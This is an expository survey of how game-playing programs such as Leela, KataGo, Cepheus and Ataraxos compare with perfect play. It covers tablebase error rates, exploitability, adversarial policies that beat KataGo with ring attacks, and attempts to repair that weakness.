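Both programs had databases of all positions with 34 or fewer stones, so the games stopped there and every error came earlier. Some came from the programs' opening books, as early as the third move. The commentators on the match in 2000 also made mistakes. They wrote that Softwari was at least two stones behind for the rest of game 8 after its sixth move, but the database shows that it drew level three times. Romein and Bal estimate that either program would lose to the database by about 27–21.

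### Chess engines in the endgame

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) made similar comparisons in chess, using tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero on endgames with three or four pieces. Only moves that changed the result counted as mistakes. They compared a strong network with a weak one from very early in training, each without search and with a search of 400 simulations. The table combines their results for six types of four-piece endgame, which contain 20.6 million positions.

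| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Search removed more than 90% of each network's mistakes. The strong network with search made only 714 mistakes, 423 of them in endings with one pawn on each side. It made none in endings with three pieces.

Haque and colleagues examined queen against rook more closely. The mistakes that remained after the search came in positions where the result depended on events many moves ahead. Without search, the network did worst on rare kinds of position. For example, only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions are draws, and the network erred on 2% of those but on only 0.15% of the wins.

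A small search sometimes replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one position, the strong network slightly preferred a winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws, because the network overrated the resulting position. Leela returned to the pawn move after about 2,700 simulations. In another position, it needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move.

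Sadmine, Husna and Müller's *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* compares the two engines on three- and four-piece endgames and a 1% sample of some five-piece ones. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. These averages combine easy and hard endings. Stockfish never erred with a rook against a bare king, but it misplayed 9.6% of the drawn positions with queen against rook. Searching 400 nodes greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four cases retested.

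These percentages are a poor guide to how the engines play in tournaments. Sadmine and colleagues set both to a rating of 2850, the highest Stockfish's settings offered but hundreds of points below its full strength. Stockfish's network is also designed to evaluate positions within a deep search, so testing it without that search leaves out most of what makes the engine strong. In a real game, either engine can also look up endgames in a tablebase.

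### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no tablebases, but Martin Müller of the same group wrote an exact solver for certain endgames. It finds the stones and territory that are already safe, splits the rest of the board into independent areas, analyses each one and works out the best order in which to play them. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used it to grade one of KataGo's strongest networks. The hardest positions were 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White can win each by half a point, but usually only one or two moves work.

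| Positions | Number | Correct without search | Correct with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Same problems with the areas clearly separated | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played continuations | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier partly because many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves.

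Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits. The strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem KataGo never found the only winning move, and after about 25,600 visits it spent almost all of its search on a losing one. In another it found a winning move at 1,600 visits but stopped choosing it when given more search. It gave winning and losing moves similar chances of success in that problem, so its choice between them was close to random. They also found that KataGo's network had not learned the relative values of long corridors of territory, and often favoured a simple capture worth slightly less.

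KataGo, using 500 visits a move, also played games against the solver. Starting from won positions in the third set, it kept the win 90.8% of the time. That is lower than its 98.3% success on single moves because one mistake can lose the game. A player with an independent 98.3% chance of getting each move right would get five or six in a row right about 91% of the time.

Playing against a perfect opponent doesn't expose all of a program's weaknesses. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a hand-built network that tries to checkmate a bare king with king and rook. The network mated one optimal defender from 61.79% of the positions, but it could force mate against every possible defence from only 8.66%. A defender who plays worse moves can therefore escape from some positions where the optimal defender is mated, because those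 moves lead to positions the network handles badly. KataGo's 90.8% might also be lower against an opponent other than the solver.

### Nim, a simple game that is hard to learn

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. An optimal player writes the size of each heap in binary, one above the other, and leaves an even number of 1s in every column whenever possible. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the only move that does this is to take the whole heap of 9.

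| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Taking the whole heap of nine makes every column even, and it is the only winning move.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, used AlphaZero's methods to train a program on Nim. With five heaps, its value network distinguished winning positions from losing ones about 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to a little over 60% with six heaps and was hardly better than chance with seven. Although the seven-heap policy network was also close to random at choosing correct moves, the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for much of the training before levelling off.

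Even the five-heap program had severe gaps. It found the winning first move easily. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, it strongly preferred taking eight, and four million simulations did not correct this.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, who plays optimally in every position that can arise. Suppose a game starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the large heap, and after that neither player has a real choice. A player who has memorised this move is a champion, but an expert must also know what to do with the heap of two when any number of the single counters are gone.

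Telling who is winning a Nim position made up of single counters requires knowing whether the number of counters is odd or even. This is hard for a neural network to learn because removing any one counter reverses the answer. If part of a Nim position is hidden, the rest gives no clue to who is winning, whereas the visible part of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication.

To test whether the training method was at fault, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables in five-heap Nim. The table chose correct moves about twice as often as the policy network had, which suggests that most of the difficulty lay in the network. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* includes a hand-built network that plays a small version of Nim perfectly, so networks can represent the rule, but learning it from self-play is hard. Zhou and Riis used small networks and at most 100 simulations a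 move in training, so larger systems might do better.

Nim is an extreme case, and its error rates can't be applied to chess. But chess engines have similar blind spots. In a position from a game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after searching more than a million nodes. Zhou and Riis say a conventional alpha-beta search would usually find such a mate almost instantly.

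### Human errors in solved positions

Tablebases can also be used to grade human play. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) collected 24.6 million decisions from online games, mostly by amateurs with three minutes for the whole game, and 880,000 from international tournaments, all in positions with six or fewer pieces. They called a move a blunder if it worsened the game-theoretic value.

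Their best predictor of a blunder was the share of the legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential, β. A simple model explains the pattern well. If a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, the chance of a blunder is

β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the online players and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players, which gives these blunder rates.

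| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Online players | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The tournament players had more time as well as more skill, so the difference in c doesn't measure skill alone. But in this model they still blunder more often at a potential of 90% than the online players do at 50%. In the data, players rated 2700 even made more blunders at 90% than players rated 1200 did at 30%.

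Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict blunders in a sample where half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Predictions based on the difficulty of the position were 75% accurate, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time remaining. Ratings alone were more predictive, at 62%, among players facing exactly the same position. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and nobody has explained why.

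An error rate therefore depends on the positions as well as the player. With the same network and the same amount of search, KataGo scored 73.6% on the book problems and 99.7% on the easiest set. Comparing two players' error rates is fair only if both face the same or equally difficult positions.

### Approaching perfection on small boards

Small solved games show how programs improve with size. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs of many sizes on Connect Four, which has a perfect solver, and pentago, for which they had a nearly perfect one. Playing strength grew as N^α, where N is the size of the network, and the exponent α was almost the same in both games. Strength is defined so that the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds of winning, which means each tenfold increase in network size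 adds 400α Elo points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that similar laws hold, at least over part of the range, in checkers and in oware, a close relative of awari.

These laws can't continue forever in a finite game, because a program that already plays perfectly can't improve. The straight part of the curve doesn't show where it will flatten. In Hex, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured programs against perfect play on boards up to 9×9 and found that training time grew roughly exponentially with board size. So reaching perfect play on a small board doesn't show that the same methods will soon reach it on a large one.

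### From endgames to openings

A program could be much worse in openings than in the endgames where researchers can check its moves against perfect play. Leela's remaining mistakes came in positions where the result depended on events many moves ahead, as it does in nearly every opening position. There is direct evidence from awari, where the two programs played the late stages perfectly from their databases but made mistakes at move three.

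There are also good reasons to expect fewer mistakes in openings. If chess is a draw, many sensible opening moves probably keep the draw, so the blunder potential may be low. Programs that learn from self-play play the opening in every training game, while most positions in a tablebase never come up. Zhou and Riis's program played the first move of five-heap Nim correctly and failed in a less familiar position later.

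Error rates seem to change a lot over a game. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), which used an engine to judge moves, found that human professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but erred on 5–10% of moves in the middlegame and nearly 15% late in the endgame. The opening figure may understate their errors, since professionals study with similar engines.

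The same work shows how a poor definition of error can distort the comparison. With every move counted, programs appeared to err on more than a quarter of their late-game moves. Go programs usually maximise their chance of winning, so when they are well ahead they give up points that no longer matter. With all moves excluded after the first time a player's winning chances fell below 10% or rose above 90%, the programs' error rate was 2.1%, less than half the professionals'.

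### A rating for perfect chess

Nobody can grade engines against perfect play over whole games of chess, so some people have tried to estimate how a perfect player would rate. Regan estimates a rating no higher than 3500 or 3600, and defends this with two arguments in *Truth From Zero?*.

His first argument extends a line. Among human players, average error falls almost exactly in a straight line as ratings rise, so he extends the line to an error of zero. One version of the fit is

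rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error in pawns,

which gives 3571 for a player with no errors. The assumption is that the line stays straight for almost 900 points beyond the best players in the data. The formula would also give 3571 to a copy of the judge, Rybka 3 at depth 13, whose real strength was 2700 or less. The line fits people well, but the point where it ends has no clear connection with optimal play.

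In the second argument, Regan assumes that a slightly randomised version of a top engine would score at least 10–15% against any strategy. The randomness prevents an opponent from preparing one winning game and repeating it. By the Elo formula, an opponent that scores 85–90% is about 300 to 380 points stronger. The Top Chess Engine Championship rated Stockfish at 3226 in late 2017, so the upper limit on ratings would be between about 3530 and 3610.

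In the comments, Peter Gerdes objected that perfect play need not earn the highest possible rating, because a player with unlimited computing power could simulate every likely opponent and find the moves that lead them into mistakes. Regan answered that his assumption already covers any strategy, and that a program scoring over 90% against the randomised engine would refute the assumption. However, no test can confirm it for every strategy.

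The rating of 3652 that Dionisopoulos and colleagues give for Stockfish in April 2026 comes from a different pool, the Computer Chess Rating Lists, so it can't be compared directly with the rating for perfect play, which it exceeds. In 2017 Stockfish's rating on this list was above 3400, at least 170 points higher than the championship's rating. Subtracting the same difference would put the 2026 version below 3500 on Regan's scale, although the gap between the lists may have changed since then.

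Comparing ratings from one kind of list is more useful. Zhou and Riis give Stockfish 8, the version Regan had in mind, a rating of 3375 on popular engine lists in August 2021. If that is comparable with the 2026 figure, Stockfish 8 should score about 17% against the current version, which is consistent with Regan's assumption that it would score at least 10–15% against anyone. If his assumption is right, a perfect player would be only about 25 to 105 points stronger than today's Stockfish.

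### What the many draws imply

The best evidence that chess engines are close to perfect may be that they so often draw with each other, and that correspondence players who use them do too. This argument assumes that chess is a draw with perfect play and that a mistake usually loses the game. The second assumption is doubtful when both players use similar programs, because the opponent may overlook the same thing.

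Suppose each player makes a mistake that turns a draw into a loss in a fraction e of games, and the opponent exploits it with probability x. When such mistakes are rare, a fraction of about 2ex of the games have a winner.

| Mistakes per player | Chance the opponent exploits one | Games drawn | A perfect player's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of games | 100% | 98% | 3 points |
| 10% of games | 10% | 98% | 35 points |

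The draw rate is the same in both rows, but a perfect player, who exploits every mistake, would have a lead ten times as large in the second row. The lead could be even larger if the perfect player also chose positions where the engine is more likely to go wrong. A high draw rate therefore shows that the engines rarely exploit each other's mistakes, but gives only a rough idea of how many they make.

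Extrapolating draw rates gives a very different estimate from Regan's. If the share of draws kept rising with rating in a straight line, it would reach 100% only at a rating of around 5,200. That assumes a straight line over an even longer range, and the draw rate also depends on the openings and on how similar the players are. Reasonable-looking methods give answers more than 1,500 points apart, so none of them can be trusted to measure the distance to perfect play.

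### The handicap a perfect Go player could give

Long before programs overtook them, Go professionals liked to guess how many handicap stones they would need against a perfect player, and three or four was a common answer. To guess accurately, they would have to judge how far their own play falls short of perfect, which is difficult when the better moves are ones they have never seen.

Shin Jinseo won two of three games against KataGo after receiving a two-stone handicap, which is a partial check on how close KataGo is to perfect play. If a perfect player could give the best professionals three or four stones, KataGo would still be a stone or more short of perfect play. But three games are weak evidence of how many stones KataGo can give them, and no game can test how many a perfect player could give.

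The guess also depends on what the perfect player is trying to do. If only the result counts, every move in a lost position is equally optimal, as in chess at rook odds. A perfect player that maximised the score against best defence would lose by as little as possible, but might never set traps for human opponents. One that knew human weaknesses could probably give more stones.

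## Defeats by opponents trained to find weaknesses

An opponent who knows a player's weaknesses can gain more from them than a perfect player who doesn't. Exploitability is the most any opponent could gain against that player, beyond the value of the game.

A rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The value of the game is zero, because a player who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent.

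| Opponent always plays | Against rock (½) | Against paper (¼) | Against scissors (¼) | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +¼ |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −¼ |

The best reply is to play paper every time, so this player's exploitability is a quarter of a point per game. Match results may never reveal this weakness, because the rock player breaks even against someone who chooses at random and would finish near the top of a tournament full of people who favour scissors.

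An opponent doesn't have to be good at the game to exploit this weakness. Always playing paper is a bad strategy in general, because anyone who notices can win every game with scissors.

### Poker, where the best opponent can be computed

A computer can calculate exploitability in heads-up limit hold'em, which is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. If one player's strategy never changes, only the other player has decisions to make. The computer can use the fixed strategy's probabilities to work out how likely each hidden hand is after any sequence of bets, then work backward to find the most profitable action at every point. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, and this calculation became practical only in 2011.

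*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 article in *Science*, describes a program called Cepheus whose exploitability is very close to zero. Cepheus learned by playing both sides, tracking how much better other actions would have done at each decision point and choosing the better ones more often. After 68 days on a cluster of 200 computers, its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the game's basic stake) per hand.

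Bowling and colleagues compare this with the effect of luck. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years would play about 61 million hands. Results vary by about 5 big blinds per hand, so even over that many hands, luck could hide an edge of about one thousandth of a big blind per hand. The best possible opponent could therefore play Cepheus for a lifetime without showing that it has any weakness. This shows, without any games against humans, that Cepheus is close to optimal.

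They also had older programs play Cepheus. The table gives both measures in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the best possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 267 |
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 1 |

The poker program Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, but the best possible opponent would have won 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it. That is nearly five times what a professional typically hopes to win from a weaker player. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per hand.

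The 2009 version of Hyperborean did slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 version, though the difference is within the margin of error, but its exploitability was two thirds higher. The match results gave no sign of this increase. Even a nearly perfect opponent like Cepheus is poor at exposing weaknesses because it is not designed to find them. Cepheus won less than a twentieth of the most an opponent could have won from the 2009 program.

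### Training an opponent against KataGo

Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best strategy against a given Go program. Researchers can only train an opponent and measure how well it does against the program. The best possible opponent would do at least as well, so the result is a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If the trained opponent fails, the program may still have a weakness that the training didn't find.

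A perfect player might well beat today's programs in almost every game, and a program that loses nearly every time has almost the highest exploitability possible. A high lower bound on exploitability is therefore not surprising by itself. In Go, how little computation it takes to find a winning strategy matters more, as does whether that strategy wins through good play or by exploiting a particular weakness.

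Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against fixed versions of KataGo. Each opponent learned only from its own moves in these games, so it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. When looking ahead, a program trained by self-play assumes that its opponent would choose moves as it does, but these opponents used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but didn't use its weights. Because each opponent began with random play, they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions, and then to deeper searches, as it began to win.

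A game of Go ends when both players pass. A program trained to beat KataGo first learned to create positions in which KataGo's policy network, playing without search, passed while it was behind on points under the computer rules it was trained on. The program then passed too, which won it 99.9% of games. Its training took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the program lost all of its next 1,000 games.

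They repeated the training against the patched KataGo, this time using just under 14% of KataGo's training compute, and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that the new opponent builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the previous move. In some games the estimate first swings wildly, which is the kind of contradiction that consistency checks are designed to detect.

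| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. With only 50 games, the 95% interval for the trained opponent's win rate at ten million visits runs from about 58% to 84%, but searching longer clearly helps KataGo without solving the problem.

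The same opponent, with no further training, beat two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1% and 3.5% of games. A player of its general ability should never beat either program. People transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the game records and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start with which a professional would beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including Fine Art.

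KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness in those years of ordinary play, even though a person can learn to do so from a few game records.

### A cycle from amateur to KataGo and back

The trained opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the trained opponent, so the results are non-transitive. If they were transitive, as the Elo formula assumes, a 97.3% score against KataGo would put the trained opponent about 620 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat the trained opponent higher still.

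Wang and colleagues wanted to see such a cycle before calling their result an attack, because a program that also beat everyone else would simply be a better Go player.

The cycle seems to contradict the well-known claim in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) that the strategies in a game form a shape like a spinning top. Height stands for general strength, and width for the number of cycles among strategies of similar strength. The top is widest around the middle, where many styles beat one another, and narrows towards the best play, where skill matters more than style.

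Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the wide part of Go contains a cycle at least 2^1000 strategies long. Their proof uses players who identify themselves to each other through their opening moves. Each then consults a list of who is supposed to beat whom, and the designated loser loses on purpose. Nobody plays like this, so the proof doesn't show that people will meet such huge cycles.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested whether the top narrows by running standard search programs with different depths and random seeds, which gave them about a thousand players for most of the games they studied. They found the expected shape, but they tested Go only on a 3×3 board. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common at middling skill. Neither sample was likely to include a player like the one that beat KataGo,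 which had practised for millions of games against one frozen opponent.

In the simplest version of the theory, players fall into layers. Everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one, so cycles can only form within a layer. The trained opponent beats KataGo, an amateur beats the trained opponent, and KataGo beats the amateur, so all three must be in the same layer. A professional who beats that amateur and loses to KataGo must be in it too. This layer therefore includes most of the range of human ability as well as a program far above it.

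Either this simple version is wrong for Go, or the narrow part of the spinning top starts above KataGo's level. Czarnecki and colleagues say that real games don't have such neat layers, and they also give a looser version that ranks groups of strategies instead of individual ones. The KataGo result doesn't refute the looser version, but it shows that a program far stronger than all ordinary opponents can still lose to one trained to beat it.

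### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent about 50% more, and it used a variation of the attack to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

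Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's method, by then used in a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo and its attacker took turns training against each other. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that the convolutional network might have learned a rule for judging groups that fails on large rings.

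All three defended programs lost to newly trained opponents. In the table, a figure for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
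| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | ring, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and the superko rule against repeated positions then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. The other attacks all used rings of different shapes. People find the differences minor and the attacks no harder to stop, but a network that had learned to handle one kind of ring often failed against the next.

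Convolutional networks are unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the result for the vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never be led to explore such positions.

After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker rarely won when KataGo searched 4,096 visits. But that attacker had used less than 5% of the computing spent on the defended program, and it still won most games at 512 visits, which is probably enough for superhuman play. Since nobody can compute exploitability in Go, Tseng and colleagues propose practical substitutes, such as how much computing an attacker needs and whether the program makes losing mistakes that a person would avoid. The defences somewhat increased the computing needed, but none of the three stopped the program from making such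 mistakes.

These networks are from 2023 and 2024, so the win rates may not apply to current versions of KataGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for varied situations in which a program plays badly. This is faster than training an opponent and works with many kinds of program. But such a situation matters in a real game only if an opponent can bring it about, and a trained opponent shows that it can by winning from the normal start.

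### Was KataGo ever superhuman?

A LessWrong post is titled "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs". There is a good case for this if superhuman means reliably beating the strongest human players under normal conditions. The people who beat KataGo followed the ordinary rules. They had prepared for a particular opponent, but professionals routinely do that, and critics of the Deep Blue rematch thought it unfair that Kasparov couldn't. A top professional who learned the ring attack would almost certainly have beaten the 2022 version of KataGo, since Pelrine could do so even when giving it a nine-stone handicap.

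On this view, KataGo stopped being superhuman when the attack became public. The program had not changed, but "superhuman" compares a program with people, and people had learned how to beat it.

Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman. They treat average strength and worst-case strength as separate properties, and good evidence supports this distinction. Hyperborean's exploitability rose while its results held steady. KataGo beats professionals in the positions that normally arise, and misjudging rings of stones does not make its advice about those positions any worse. Adding the attack to a tiny share of its training games also stopped the original opponent, which suggests that this weakness affected only a small part of the game.

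It's also hard to compare people and programs fairly on worst-case strength. Nobody has trained an opponent through millions of games against a human champion who never learns from a loss. Such training might find blind spots in champions too, but a real champion would notice after a defeat or two and change their play. A fixed program can't change its play, so the same strategy keeps beating it.

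The second view describes KataGo better, but the first is still a fair warning to anyone who assumes that no human can beat a superhuman program. Average strength matters most to a player who wants advice on an opening, while the worst case matters more to someone who would bet on KataGo against any challenger.

### Recent claims in games with hidden information

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. Good players have to vary their setups and bluff because an opponent can exploit predictable habits, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program designed to approximate an unexploitable strategy. DeepNash reached the level of human experts, but not that of the very best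 players.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) claim the first superhuman result in Stratego for their program Ataraxos. The first version of the paper, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, called the program's level "vastly superhuman". The main evidence is a twenty-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom many consider the best player ever. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

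To give Niemeijer a chance to find hidden weaknesses, Sokota and colleagues spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare between them, told him that the program wouldn't adapt to his play, and paid him extra for each win or draw. If the two players were equal and the games independent, a result as lopsided as 15 wins to 1 would happen about once in 3,900 series. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer was changing his approach, but that should have helped him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

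This is strong evidence that Ataraxos is better than the best human players as they play now, and a little evidence that its weaknesses aren't obvious. It is much weaker evidence of how Ataraxos would do against an opponent who trains against it. Niemeijer had only twenty games to find a weakness, while KataGo's weakness remained through years of public play. The training method gives some reason for optimism, because it pushes the program to keep some randomness in its play and limits how far its strategy can shift in each update. Together, these measures dampen the cycling that plain self-play can cause in such games. But Sokota and colleagues also found that reducing the push towards randomness too quickly made the program's play much less varied, and often easy to exploit.

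The claims for two other games also rest on matches. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) calls its program Obscuro superhuman at Fog of War chess, where players can't see the whole board. Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength and then played a twenty-game match against the top-ranked human. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, ran their program on the public ladder of an online strategy game for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The 189–67 score clearly rules out equal strength, while 32–18 alone barely does. The player who lost 189–67 also had far more chances to find a weakness, over 256 games, than Niemeijer had.

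A more demanding test of Ataraxos would be to train an opponent against a fixed copy of it. Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train. If an attack used the same share of its target's training compute as the one on KataGo, it would cost a few hundred dollars, plus the cost of playing against the program's full search.

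## What winning shows about a program's objective

Most of the tests so far assume that a program is trying to win, and their verdicts often depend on that assumption. Half of the wrong moves in the awari match changed only the margin, so they were mistakes only if the programs were playing for stones rather than just for the win. Nobody can see a program's objective on the board, and people can't reliably predict a superhuman program's moves either.

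### Predicting the result but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher and writer on artificial intelligence, asks what it means to believe in the skill of a player whose moves one can't predict. He imagines a game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart. He would guess that either player's next move is the one that looks best to him, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better must therefore be a prediction about something other than single moves.

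He answers that he expects the final position to be a win for Kasparov (resigning counts as a move that leads to a lost position). The more probability he gives to that outcome, compared with a draw or a win for Mr. G, the better he thinks Kasparov is. Kasparov could win in a vast number of final positions, but the prediction still has content because a vast number of others would prove it wrong.

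Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive because of what he knows about his friend. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district. Ordinary shortcuts in prediction also give the intermediate steps. If someone turns a coin over every minute, the simple rule that gives the face it will show after 100 minutes also gives the face after 37.

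This prediction requires that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. Similarly, anyone who expects a chess program to win assumes that it is playing to win and that it is good at chess. If it loses, one of these assumptions may be wrong, but the loss alone doesn't show which.

### Pinballs and thermostats

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that nobody can easily calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Other readers answered that the ball simply moves down wherever it can, and repeating that rule is enough to predict where it ends. The objection fails because the ball's final position depends on nobody interfering with its path. If someone blocks the hole, the ball stops somewhere else, whereas a driver who finds a road closed takes another and still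 reaches the airport.

Another reader offered a better counterexample: a thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at that temperature, although nobody knows when it will switch the heating on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. The reader concluded that Kasparov and the driver are examples of the same thing, a system that keeps choosing whatever action serves its goal, and that predicting what such a system will achieve is not mysterious.

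This objection mostly succeeds. It shows that a predictable result with unpredictable steps, even one that survives interference, isn't evidence of much intelligence. But anyone who reads the thermometer can predict what the thermostat will do next. A weaker chess player sees the whole position and still can't predict a stronger player's next move, because that would require knowing which moves are good.

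### What a surprising move implies

Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. A weaker player therefore can't always predict its moves, but may still be fairly sure of the outcome. The online encyclopedia Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a character far more intelligent than himself. Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. An observer can often predict a chess engine's moves by running a second copy, but that doesn't help people who have to find the move themselves.

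Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary program, RandomBlue, to distinguish uncertainty about a stronger player's moves from ordinary randomness. Before each turn, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to play each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random with those probabilities. On any single turn, the observer gives each move the same probability for both programs. But over a whole game, the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

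Suppose every turn offers two plausible moves, one of which is a serious mistake, and Deep Blue always avoids it. The observer is 90% sure each time which move is right, and is right 90% of the time. RandomBlue then chooses correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Over 30 turns, it avoids every mistake in only about one game in 400.

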